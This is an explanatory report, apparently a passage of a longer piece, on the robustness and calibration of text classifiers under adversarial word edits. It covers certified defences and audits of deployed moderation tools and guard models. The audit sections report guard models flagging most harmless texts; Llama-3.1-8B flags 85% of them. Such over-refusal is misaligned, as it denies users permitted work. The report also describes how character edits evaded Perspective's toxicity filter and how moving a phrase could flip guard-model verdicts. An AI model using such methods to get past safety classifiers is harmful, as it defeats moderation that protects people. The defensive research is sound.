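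Some older detectors use word frequency, because searches often replace common words with rarer ones. Others use density, checking whether a text's vector lies far from those of ordinary texts. Tuck and Verma chose TextShield and the sharpness detector for comparison because both had done better than such methods in earlier tests.

A team that uses a closed system such as Jev sees only the probabilities, so it cannot compute the gradients that GPS needs. Tuck and Verma suggest computing them on a substitute model. Confidence is easier to use in practice because every classifier already returns it.

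### How many alarms are right

In these tests, half of the texts were altered, but in most applications the share is probably far smaller. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 film reviews are altered, and that a flag catches 40 of them but also marks 5% of the 9,900 unaltered reviews, which is 495. Only 40 of the 535 flagged reviews, or about 7.5%, are then actually altered.

In general, if a is the share of altered texts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

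share of alarms that are right = a × d / [a × d + (1 − a) × f]

If 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews were altered, the same flag would raise 850 alarms, and 47% of them would be correct. With only 100 altered reviews, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4% for half of the alarms to be correct, assuming the flag still caught 40 of the altered reviews.

Even a better detector can raise mostly false alarms. GPS's average accuracy of 88.5% on a balanced test could mean that it catches 88.5% of altered texts and raises false alarms for 11.5% of ordinary ones. Among the 10,000 reviews, it would then catch 88 or 89 altered ones but raise about 1,139 false alarms, so only 7.2% of its alarms would be right. The same accuracy could also come from a detection rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, in which case 14% of its alarms would be right.

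Whether 535 alarms are too many depends on how much work each check takes and how much damage an altered review can do. Checking 535 reviews at random would turn up only five or six altered ones, so the flag is much better than chance. It misses the other 60 altered reviews, so 0.6% of the unflagged reviews are altered, compared with 1% of all reviews. This is a small improvement for a team that relies on the unflagged labels.

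A flag that is poor at detecting altered texts can still be quite good at finding cases that need attention, because some of its false alarms may be reviews that the classifier mislabelled. If the classifier had mislabelled 200 of the 495 ordinary reviews flagged, those and the 40 altered reviews would make 240 cases worth correcting or investigating among the 535 flagged, or 45%.

### Why AUROC cannot justify a threshold

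AUROC summarises the ranking across all thresholds, including those that would flag half of the ordinary texts. A team that can accept false alarms on only 5% of ordinary texts will never use most of these thresholds. The invented classifiers below give the same scores to ordinary texts but different scores to altered ones.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on ordinary texts | 90% at 0.99, 10% at 0.60 | 90% at 0.99, 10% at 0.60 |
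| Confidence on altered texts | All at 0.80 | 80% at 0.50, 20% at 0.99 |
| AUROC of low confidence | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Altered texts caught with at most 5% false alarms | None | 80% |

For classifier A, an altered text has lower confidence than 90% of the ordinary texts, so the AUROC is 0.90. But any threshold high enough to catch the altered texts, which have a confidence of 0.80, also flags the 10% of ordinary texts with a confidence of 0.60. This exceeds the 5% limit on false alarms, so no allowed threshold catches any altered texts. For classifier B, the AUROC is slightly lower, but a threshold of 0.55 catches 80% of the altered texts without any false alarms.

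Real systems can come close to the first case. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that low confidence ranked manipulated inputs well on three systems, but a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% missed 51% to 70% of the manipulated inputs.

A team should therefore decide how many false alarms it can handle, use ordinary texts to find the threshold that produces that many, and measure how many altered texts that threshold catches. Finding the threshold reliably takes many ordinary texts. If a threshold produces five false alarms on 100 ordinary texts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 11%, which is roughly 160 to 1,100 false alarms for the 9,900 ordinary reviews in the example.

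## Experiments and proofs that aim to keep the score steady

A developer can also try to make the classifier itself less fragile, so that fewer texts need a flag, by repairing spelling or training at a high temperature. Researchers have also trained classifiers on edited texts, averaged several predictions, and built classifiers that provably keep the same label under any edit from a fixed list. All these methods can go too far, because a classifier also becomes steadier if it ignores changes that matter, such as "good" becoming "bad".

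### Training on edited texts

The simplest method is to train on edited copies of the texts as well as the originals, keeping the same labels. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) made four copies of each film review by randomly swapping words for near-synonyms. They then used a genetic search to look for word swaps that would make a convolutional network misclassify reviews. The network's accuracy under this attack was 7.9% after ordinary training and 35.2% after training with the copies.

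The copies were only partly effective because the median review had about 10³¹ possible versions. A few random copies cover almost none of these, while the search looks for the worst one. The same method raised accuracy from about 40% to about 70% on a task with short sentence pairs, where the search could change only one of the two sentences.

The kind of edit used in retraining also matters. Ahmed and colleagues retrained their Bangla encoders in three ways. The BAE attack flipped 56.2% of the correct labels after training on paraphrases, 54.8% after back-translations, and 51.7% after a mixture of all their edits. The mixture gave the lowest or joint lowest figure for all five kinds of edit. But they trained each encoder only once per method and have not yet tested the encoders without retraining, so the total gain is unknown.

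Training on altered inputs can also worsen a classifier's calibration. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) measured this on small photographs. The ECE on unaltered photographs was 0.031 after ordinary training and 0.207 after training on altered ones. The second network was probably underconfident, because an attack that raised its confidence lowered its ECE to 0.119. A classifier trained this way may therefore need a new temperature.

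### The single-word defence

Xu and colleagues designed training texts specifically against one-word flips. They used three kinds of edit, each of which replaces one word and keeps the label:

- A random edit puts any word from the vocabulary in a random position.
- A gradient-based edit makes the swap that, by the first-order estimate, most lowers the probability of the correct label.
- A special-word edit inserts a word that is much more common under another label, such as a word typical of negative reviews in a positive one.

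Half of each training batch received gradient-based edits. The other half was a random mixture of unedited texts and the other two kinds.

Averaged over four datasets, the defence raised ρ, the share of text–word pairs in which the word cannot flip the text from any position, by 14.6 percentage points for BERT and 13.9 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of it. The success rate of Xu and colleagues' own one-word search fell by 30.4 and 21.2 points. Accuracy on unedited texts never fell by more than 1.3 points. These are BERT's results on short film reviews, where A2T is an earlier method that also trains on edits chosen with gradients:

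| Training | Accuracy, unedited | ρ, training texts | ρ, test texts | Success of one-word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 86.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| Random edits only | 87.5% | 98.2% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| A2T | 88.3% | 90.4% | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| Full defence | 87.5% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 61.8% |

Much of the gain in ρ did not carry over to the test texts, where the average gains over the four datasets were 8.7 and 8.4 points. The search still flipped most of the film reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, and its success on film reviews did not fall at all for DistilBERT. Against searches that may change several words, the defence helped in 20 of 24 combinations of search, classifier and dataset.

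A ρ of 99.8% is also suspiciously high, since ρ includes swaps that reverse the meaning. If "dreadful" replaces "wonderful" in a one-sentence review, the label often should change. The gradient-based edits are likely to include such swaps, because a strongly negative word tends to lower the score of a positive review, and training then teaches the network to label the edited review "positive" anyway. The nearly unchanged accuracy shows that BERT can still classify whole reviews, most of which contain several clues. A contrast set, in which small edits change the correct label, would show whether BERT now ignores single words that matter.

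### Averaging over models or rewordings

Averaging the probabilities of several models reduces a jump if an edit affects the models differently. If a synonym lowers one model's score by 0.30 and leaves two others unchanged, the average falls by only 0.10. But if all three models learned from the same reviews to associate "Spielberg" with praise, deleting his name lowers all three scores and averaging does not help. Boulila and colleagues averaged three encoders, and removing a few well-chosen words still flipped some of the labels.

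A developer with only one model can average its scores over several rewordings of the same text. In the earlier example of 500 pairs of film reviews, swapping a synonym moved the score between 0.9 and 0.6 in 200 pairs. If the classifier scored both versions and returned the average, both reviews in each of these pairs would get 0.75, and no swap in the test set would change a score.

However, the ECE would rise from zero to 0.06. All the reviews still scored 0.9 would now be positive, but only half of those still scored 0.6 would be positive, because the pairs that used to cancel these errors would have moved to 0.75. The Brier score would still improve, from 0.33 to 0.31. Mapping 0.9 to 1.0 and 0.6 to 0.5 would then remove the calibration error. Boulila and colleagues also had to recalibrate after averaging.

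Averaging the score over ten rewordings of a text requires ten runs of the classifier and a program that can reword the text without changing its meaning. If that program sometimes drops a "not", the average mixes scores for texts with opposite meanings.

### Carrying ranges through the network

None of these methods can rule out that a better search would find an edit that flips the prediction. Interval bound propagation can rule this out for edits from a fixed list. Jia and colleagues allowed each word to change into one of at most eight near neighbours in a vector space designed to keep words with opposite meanings apart. They also used a language model to exclude swaps that made the text much less plausible.

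Suppose the review is "wonderful film", and the list allows "marvellous" or "great" for "wonderful" and "movie" for "film". With invented embeddings of two coordinates, the ranges are:

| Words allowed | Embeddings | Range of coordinate 1 | Range of coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful, marvellous, great | (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, 0.5), (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| film, movie | (0.1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.2) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

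If the network first adds the two vectors, the sums lie between 0.9 and 1.2 and between 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose the logit margin in favour of "positive" is three times the first sum minus twice the second. It is lowest when the first sum is as small as possible and the second as large as possible:

lowest margin = 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.1

highest margin = 3 × 1.2 − 2 × 0.3 = 3.0

The lowest margin is above zero, so all six versions of the review get the label "positive". The calculation also shows that the confidence stays between 0.75 and 0.95.

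Real networks have more layers, but each step follows the same principle. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the program multiplies positive weights by the lower ends of their input ranges and negative weights by the upper ends. To multiply two ranges, it multiplies each end of one by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. A softmax output is highest when its own input is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible.

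The ranges are often wider than necessary. In the example, the lowest margin of any real version is 1.4, for "marvellous film". The calculated minimum is 1.1 because the ranges also include the point (0.8, 0.5), which is not the embedding of any allowed word. This excess width grows from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when no flip exists.

Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow. The training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the ranges start small and widen during training. An extra layer also learns to transform the word vectors so that the ranges fit the synonyms more tightly. Without this arrangement, they could not prove more than 52.2% of the labels in their development set correct. The results for the convolutional network on long film reviews were:

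| Training | Accuracy under the genetic search | Accuracy proven for all allowed swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random synonym swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns. For the network trained with interval bounds, the columns differ by less than one percentage point. Checking 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic search took over three hours.

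The method lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. If every review were either unedited or edited by such a search, the method would raise overall accuracy only when more than about 11% were edited. The network seems to have lost some useful information, because it labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly. Jia and colleagues think better optimisation or tighter bounds could recover part of the loss.

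The training also made low confidence a better warning sign that edits could flip a label. Jia and colleagues looked at reviews that a network had labelled correctly until the genetic search flipped the label. The ordinary network had been more than 70% confident in 92% of these cases, compared with 14% for the network trained with interval bounds. These figures don't cover stable reviews, so we can't tell how many of those also have low confidence and would be flagged by mistake.

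The guarantee covers any combination of swaps from the list, but not typos, insertions or deletions. Requiring it for every possible text would harm the classifier. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A network that kept its label at every step along such a chain could not distinguish praise from criticism. Proving the guarantee only for real reviews and their swapped versions avoids this, as long as the network is free to change its label somewhere along the chain.

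The method also works poorly for larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's alternative, CISS, certified 76.45% of labels on long film reviews, 7.2 points more than the next best method, and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, 6.8 points more.

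### Voting over random synonym versions

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of depth because it treats the network as a black box. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, applies it to synonym swaps by classifying many randomly reworded versions of a text and returning the most common label. In *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023) describe SAFER's guarantee as based on the statistical properties of this random ensemble.

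The basic argument is about overlap. Suppose the program replaces each word with a random choice from a list of ten. If someone swaps a word for a synonym whose list shares nine of the ten entries, 90% of the random versions are equally likely before and after the swap. Only the remaining 10% can vote differently, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than 0.10. After r such swaps, the limit is

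largest change in a vote share = 1 − 0.9ʳ

If the classifier labels 85% of the versions of a review "positive", three swaps can lower that share by at most 27.1 percentage points, to 57.9%, so the label is certain to remain "positive". Five swaps could lower it by 41 points, to 44%, so the proof fails, although the label may well stay the same.

The program can only estimate the vote from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and every prediction requires many runs. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 random versions per image for an error rate of 0.1%. The argument limits the share of votes, not the confidence the classifier gives to the original text.

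Greater overlap makes the guarantee stronger, but wider lists bring in less similar words, so the classifier can lose distinctions that matter. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's random swaps connect many words with unrelated meanings, and its accuracy on unedited texts had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list a quite different result for SAFER with BERT on long film reviews. Its accuracy was 93.5% on unedited reviews but only 9.5% under TextFooler, no better than the 10.3% of an undefended BERT. The two results could differ because the tests used different amounts of random rewording. TextFooler may also use words outside SAFER's lists, where the guarantee does not apply. Text-CRS, a later smoothing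 method, scored 91.5% on unedited reviews and 84.4% under TextFooler, so voting can work much better than it did for SAFER in this comparison.

### Limiting the slope

Bouri and Saoud's own method limits how steeply the network's outputs can change. The gradient gives the slope at one text, but a growth bound matrix M contains a limit on the slope anywhere in the permitted range. If an edit changes input coordinate j by δⱼ, output i changes by at most

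|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

In the earlier first-order example, a synonym changed the embedding of "wonderful" by (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2), and the estimated change in the margin was −1.5. If the slopes never exceed 3, 2 and 1 in size, the true change is at most 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.6. This is larger than the review's margin of 2.20, so the bound does not rule out a flip. If training halved the three limits and left the margin the same, the change would be at most 1.3 and the label could not flip.

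The method therefore adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the training loss. It does not need to generate any edited texts, and for the convolutional network an epoch took 2 seconds, compared with 5 for interval bounds. Bouri and Saoud tested it on long film reviews against PWWS, the genetic search and PSO, a search modelled on animal swarms:

| Training of the convolutional network | Unedited | PWWS | Genetic search | PSO |
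|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| With interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| With growth bounds | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |

With BERT, accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6%, and accuracy on unedited reviews was 92.1%, the same as without the defence.

These impressive results come from searches, not proofs. Bouri and Saoud call 84.3% the "certified robust accuracy" in their introduction, but their results list it as the accuracy under PSO. PWWS lowered the same network's accuracy to 76.3%, so no valid proof covering both searches' edits could certify 84.3%. Their matrix for the convolutional network also stops before the layer that computes the logits, and they derive no matrix for BERT, which supplied the word vectors to a smaller network.

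A smaller matrix does not guarantee fewer flips either, because the margins may shrink along with the slopes. The penalty also applies to every direction an embedding can move, so it discourages a strong reaction to "tedious" as much as to a synonym of "wonderful". The unchanged accuracy suggests that long reviews contain enough other clues to make up for this, but short texts would be a harder test. The bound applies only to swaps that leave the number of words unchanged.

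### Bounding the calibration error

Most of these proofs concern the label, but a confidence flag depends on the score. Emde and colleagues combine guarantees for single inputs into a limit on how poorly calibrated a classifier can be across a whole test set. They start from inputs whose labels provably cannot change and whose confidence provably stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. This makes the worst possible Brier score easy to find, because it occurs when every correct answer has confidence l and every wrong answer has confidence u.

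worst-case Brier score = (1/N) × [Σ over correct answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u²]

This version of the Brier score counts only the chosen label. In the earlier test set of 100 reviews, 54 of 60 labels were correct at a confidence of 0.95, and 26 of 40 were correct at 0.70. If edits can move the 0.95 confidences between 0.85 and 0.98 and the 0.70 confidences between 0.55 and 0.85, the Brier score can rise from 0.15 to 0.22.

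The worst case for the ECE is harder to find because errors within a bin can cancel. With 15 equal-width bins, the confidence scores that maximise the Brier score put 54 correct and 14 wrong answers at 0.85, and the ECE is 0.214. If the 54 correct answers are at 0.87 instead, they fall into the next bin, the errors no longer cancel, and the ECE is 0.365. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination of scores and bins with an optimisation program that may miss the true maximum, so they call the result approximate.

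On small photographs, the estimated worst-case ECE rose quickly with the size of the permitted change. The table shows the lowest value among networks within three points of the best proven accuracy for each training method. The last column covers networks that also trained on images altered to damage calibration, using the better of two such methods.

| Permitted change | Proven accuracy | Worst-case ECE, ordinary adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, calibration training |
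|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

A guarantee that the label will stay the same therefore does little to ensure calibration. Even the improved networks could have an ECE above 0.4 for the two larger changes, although none of the labels in the calculation would change.

A classifier can have a low worst-case ECE without being useful. The earlier program that always answers "positive, 0.70" would keep its ECE of zero under any edit that preserves the correct label.

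Emde and colleagues tested their method only on images. But the Brier score formula does not depend on the type of input, and interval bounds could supply both the fixed labels and the confidence ranges for a small text classifier. The limit would then apply to edits from the synonym list. For BERT, the ranges would first have to become much narrower.

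## What audits and users report of deployed classifiers

Most people who rely on a deployed classifier did not build it. They see a score for each text, but often can't see the model, its training data or when it was last updated. Outsiders can still test the classifier by submitting texts, editing them and comparing the scores. Researchers have audited classifiers that detect toxic comments, unsafe requests to chatbots and AI-written text.

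### Edited comments

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored online comments for toxicity since 2017. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems.

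In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and made trivial changes to the characters of the insulting words, which readers could still recognise. The average toxicity score fell from 85% to 14%. When they instead added "not" to the original phrases, so that most of them no longer insulted anyone, the average fell only to 76%.

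Hosseini and colleagues found these edits by trying changes until the score dropped. Random misspellings of the same kinds of words had less effect. Nine phrases are too few to estimate how often such an edit works.

Google's developers later built a model that reads characters instead of word pieces. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports tests of it on English comments in which a program had disguised up to half of the letters at random. The model did about as well as older models on unaltered comments and better at every level of disguise, but its AUROC also fell as more letters changed. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten additional languages, without changing the models for languages that Perspective already supported, including English.

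In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) report that Perspective still gave high scores to negated insults. They chose which words to negate partly by how much each contributed to Perspective's score, so their test contains particularly hard cases and provides little evidence of how Perspective scores ordinary comments.

Other companies' services have related weaknesses. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech, just as classifiers of film reviews rely on "Spielberg". The services also flagged too many comments that argued against hatred and missed too much hatred expressed in coded language.

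Translating a text can change its score. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective consistently gave German texts higher toxicity scores than texts in other languages, in both Twitter conversations and random Wikipedia summaries. In an earlier test that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite, an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English.

### Scores that change when the text does not

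A deployed classifier's score for the same text can also change over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web passages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The published scores dated from before September 2020. When the researchers submitted the same prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

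The prompts had not changed, but Jigsaw retrains its Perspective models and told users that it could not announce every update. The new scores also affected published comparisons of language models. HELM, a benchmark of 37 language models, relied on stored Perspective scores for its toxicity results. After rescoring, the main toxicity figure changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, and one moved from 35th to 23rd.

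An auditor who scores a comment one year and an edited version the next could mistake a model update for the effect of the edit. Scoring both versions in one session, then rescoring the original, would remove most of this risk.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat tests of Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets to preserve a record. They warn that tests of OpenAI's free moderation service could also become impossible to repeat, because developers call it by a name that always refers to the latest version.

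### What a toxicity score of 0.8 means

Perspective labels its score a "PROBABILITY", as an example response in a tutorial on the web development site CSS-Tricks shows. Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. The share is probably much lower on most websites, so fewer than 80% of the comments that score 0.8 there are probably toxic.

Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on that balanced dataset. On a website where a share a of the comments is toxic, a score of s would then correspond to a probability of

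p = a × s / [a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)]

If 5% of the comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.8 has a 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, chance of being toxic. This correction works only if the website's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in the dataset. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues doubt that the scores correspond to any real quantity, whether the frequency of toxic comments, their severity or the share of people who would call a comment toxic.

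Some researchers count a comment as toxic if it scores above 0.5 and others if it scores above 0.7, often without reporting or justifying the choice. If a typo lowers a comment's score from 0.75 to 0.65, the comment stops counting as toxic at the 0.7 threshold but still counts at 0.5. Someone outside a platform who doesn't know its threshold can't tell whether the same drop would change how the platform treats the comment.

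Perspective can also look more stable than it is. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. Later edits therefore could not change the score, however much they changed the meaning.

### Safety classifiers for chatbots

A guard model is a language model that labels a user's request, or a chatbot's reply, as safe or unsafe. Many developers publish their guard models' weights, so outsiders can compute probabilities from the logits of the two labels. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the ICLR conference in 2025) examines these probabilities for nine guard models. It excludes commercial services such as Perspective because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. The table shows results on seven datasets for the six guard models that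 can judge requests.

| Guard model | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.090 | 0.681 | 0.285 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.122 | 0.347 | 0.229 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.076 | 0.334 | 0.161 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.080 | 0.505 | 0.227 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.082 | 0.594 | 0.220 |
| WildGuard | 0.044 | 0.338 | 0.144 |

The dataset mattered at least as much as the model. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Llama-Guard had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the six models and WildGuard the highest. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the two swapped ranks. If Llama-Guard was overconfident throughout HarmBench, its ECE of 0.681 means it labelled at most 32% of the requests correctly.

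Temperature scaling helped only a little when the temperature was fitted on another dataset. When the nine guard models classified replies, a temperature fitted on one small set of requests lowered the average ECE for eight of them, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and raised it for the ninth from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Liu and colleagues also tested inputs with no content to judge. When the request was a single space, Llama-Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5%. When the request was only the word "unsafe", the probability fell to 18.2%. The user's request also affected how the model judged the chatbot's reply. With a blank reply, the average probability of "safe" was 62.1% after harmless requests and 29.0% after harmful ones.

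Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared general-purpose language models with dedicated guard models on the same texts, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. About half of the texts were harmful. These are the results for the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, all released in 2023 or 2024:

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
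| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |

OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but missed more than half of the harmful texts, more than any other model tested. A team that chose a model by ECE alone would have picked it. Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful texts, with an ECE of 0.030, but had an ECE of 0.730 on harmless ones.

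Fitting a temperature for each model on half of the texts cut its ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This did not change any labels, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of the harmless texts. The dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but several missed more harmful texts of kinds outside their documented coverage.

A newer guard model reverses the usual question. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, developed, hides parts of a request and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the request is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe:

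score = log P(request | unsafe) − log P(request | safe)

A positive LLaDA-Guard score means "unsafe". Every word contributes to the score, which should make it harder for one striking phrase to decide the label. With older guard models, moving such a phrase elsewhere in the request could reverse the verdict. In its developers' tests, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a recent conventional guard model. No independent group has confirmed this comparison. The developers convert the score to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe requests are equally common, so the probability needs the same correction as Perspective's where unsafe requests are rare.

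Outsiders cannot measure calibration this way when a company hides the probabilities, which is why Hu could not compute an ECE from the label probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes a workaround that trains a second model to estimate whether a guard model's decision is correct. On 13 datasets not used to train the second model, the best combination still had an average ECE of 0.206. That is better than assuming every decision is correct, but too inaccurate for setting a threshold from costs.

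### Detectors of AI-written text

Whether an AI-text detector labels a text correctly depends on who or what wrote it, which the text does not record. A reviewer can reread a comment to judge whether it is toxic, but may have no comparable way to check a detector's verdict on an essay.

Early detectors of AI-written text were unreliable. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own test and labelled 9% of human-written ones as AI-written. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-written.

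Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found much better results for newer commercial products. They collected 1,992 passages, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text, or the reverse, on medium-length and long passages, and made only slightly more errors on short ones. Two other commercial detectors, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, were less accurate, especially on passages under 50 words.

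Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors under a fixed limit on false accusations. Only Pangram could keep false accusations to 0.5% and still detect AI-written text well.

In October 2026, after a writer in *The Atlantic* accused the winner of a literary prize of using a language model, the linguist Emily Bender objected in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026) to treating such figures as proof about a single text. She also criticised how Pangram's maker reports its results. On its website, the company reports in one case study that the detector caught 998 of 1,000 texts by a Google model, and in another that it wrongly flagged none of 25,996 student essays. Each test covers only one kind of error, so a program that always answered "AI" would get a perfect score on the first, and one that always answered "human" would get a perfect score on the second.

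Bender considers a perfect result suspicious in itself, because it often means the test was flawed, for example because test texts got into the training data. She does not show that this happened here. If the essays were a fair test, zero errors in 25,996 would mean that the true error rate for essays of that kind is unlikely to be above about 0.012%, or one in 8,700.

Such a low error rate would be strong evidence about a similar student essay, but a prize-winning short story comes from a different population. The share of AI-written texts also matters. If 1% of texts were AI-written, a detector that caught them all and wrongly flagged 0.5% of human-written texts would be wrong about a third of the texts it flagged. Bender points out that Pangram's website also carries the headline "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", supported only by Pangram's own scores. She sees the accusations as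 part of a wider pattern in which Black authors in particular have to prove their work is their own.

Most of the evidence on editing concerns rewriting by programs. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram still caught most AI-written passages after a tool modified them to look human, while the other two commercial detectors were easier to mislead. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had language models polish human-written texts and found that detectors often labelled even minimally polished ones as AI-written. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much help from a program a text can have and still count as human writing. These results don't show how far a score moves when writers change a few words themselves.

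### How people react to confident mistakes

People who use a classifier's scores also judge how reliable those scores are. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game that tested this by showing participants an AI system's answers and its stated confidence. Even a few answers with misleading confidence reduced participants' trust and worsened their results in the game, and trust recovered very slowly. Wrong answers given with high confidence affected trust differently from correct answers given with low confidence.

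A confident mistake doesn't prove that a classifier is miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 20 labels, each with a confidence of 0.95, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Most users of such a classifier would therefore soon see a confident mistake.

Overconfidence is just as hard to notice. If only 90% of the labels scored 0.95 were correct, 39% of users who each checked 20 of them would still see at most one mistake, the average number for a calibrated classifier.

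Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, found that miscalibrated confidence made people's decisions worse and that people had difficulty detecting it. In a second experiment, telling participants how well calibrated the system was helped them recognise miscalibration, but they then relied on the system too little, and their decisions did not improve.
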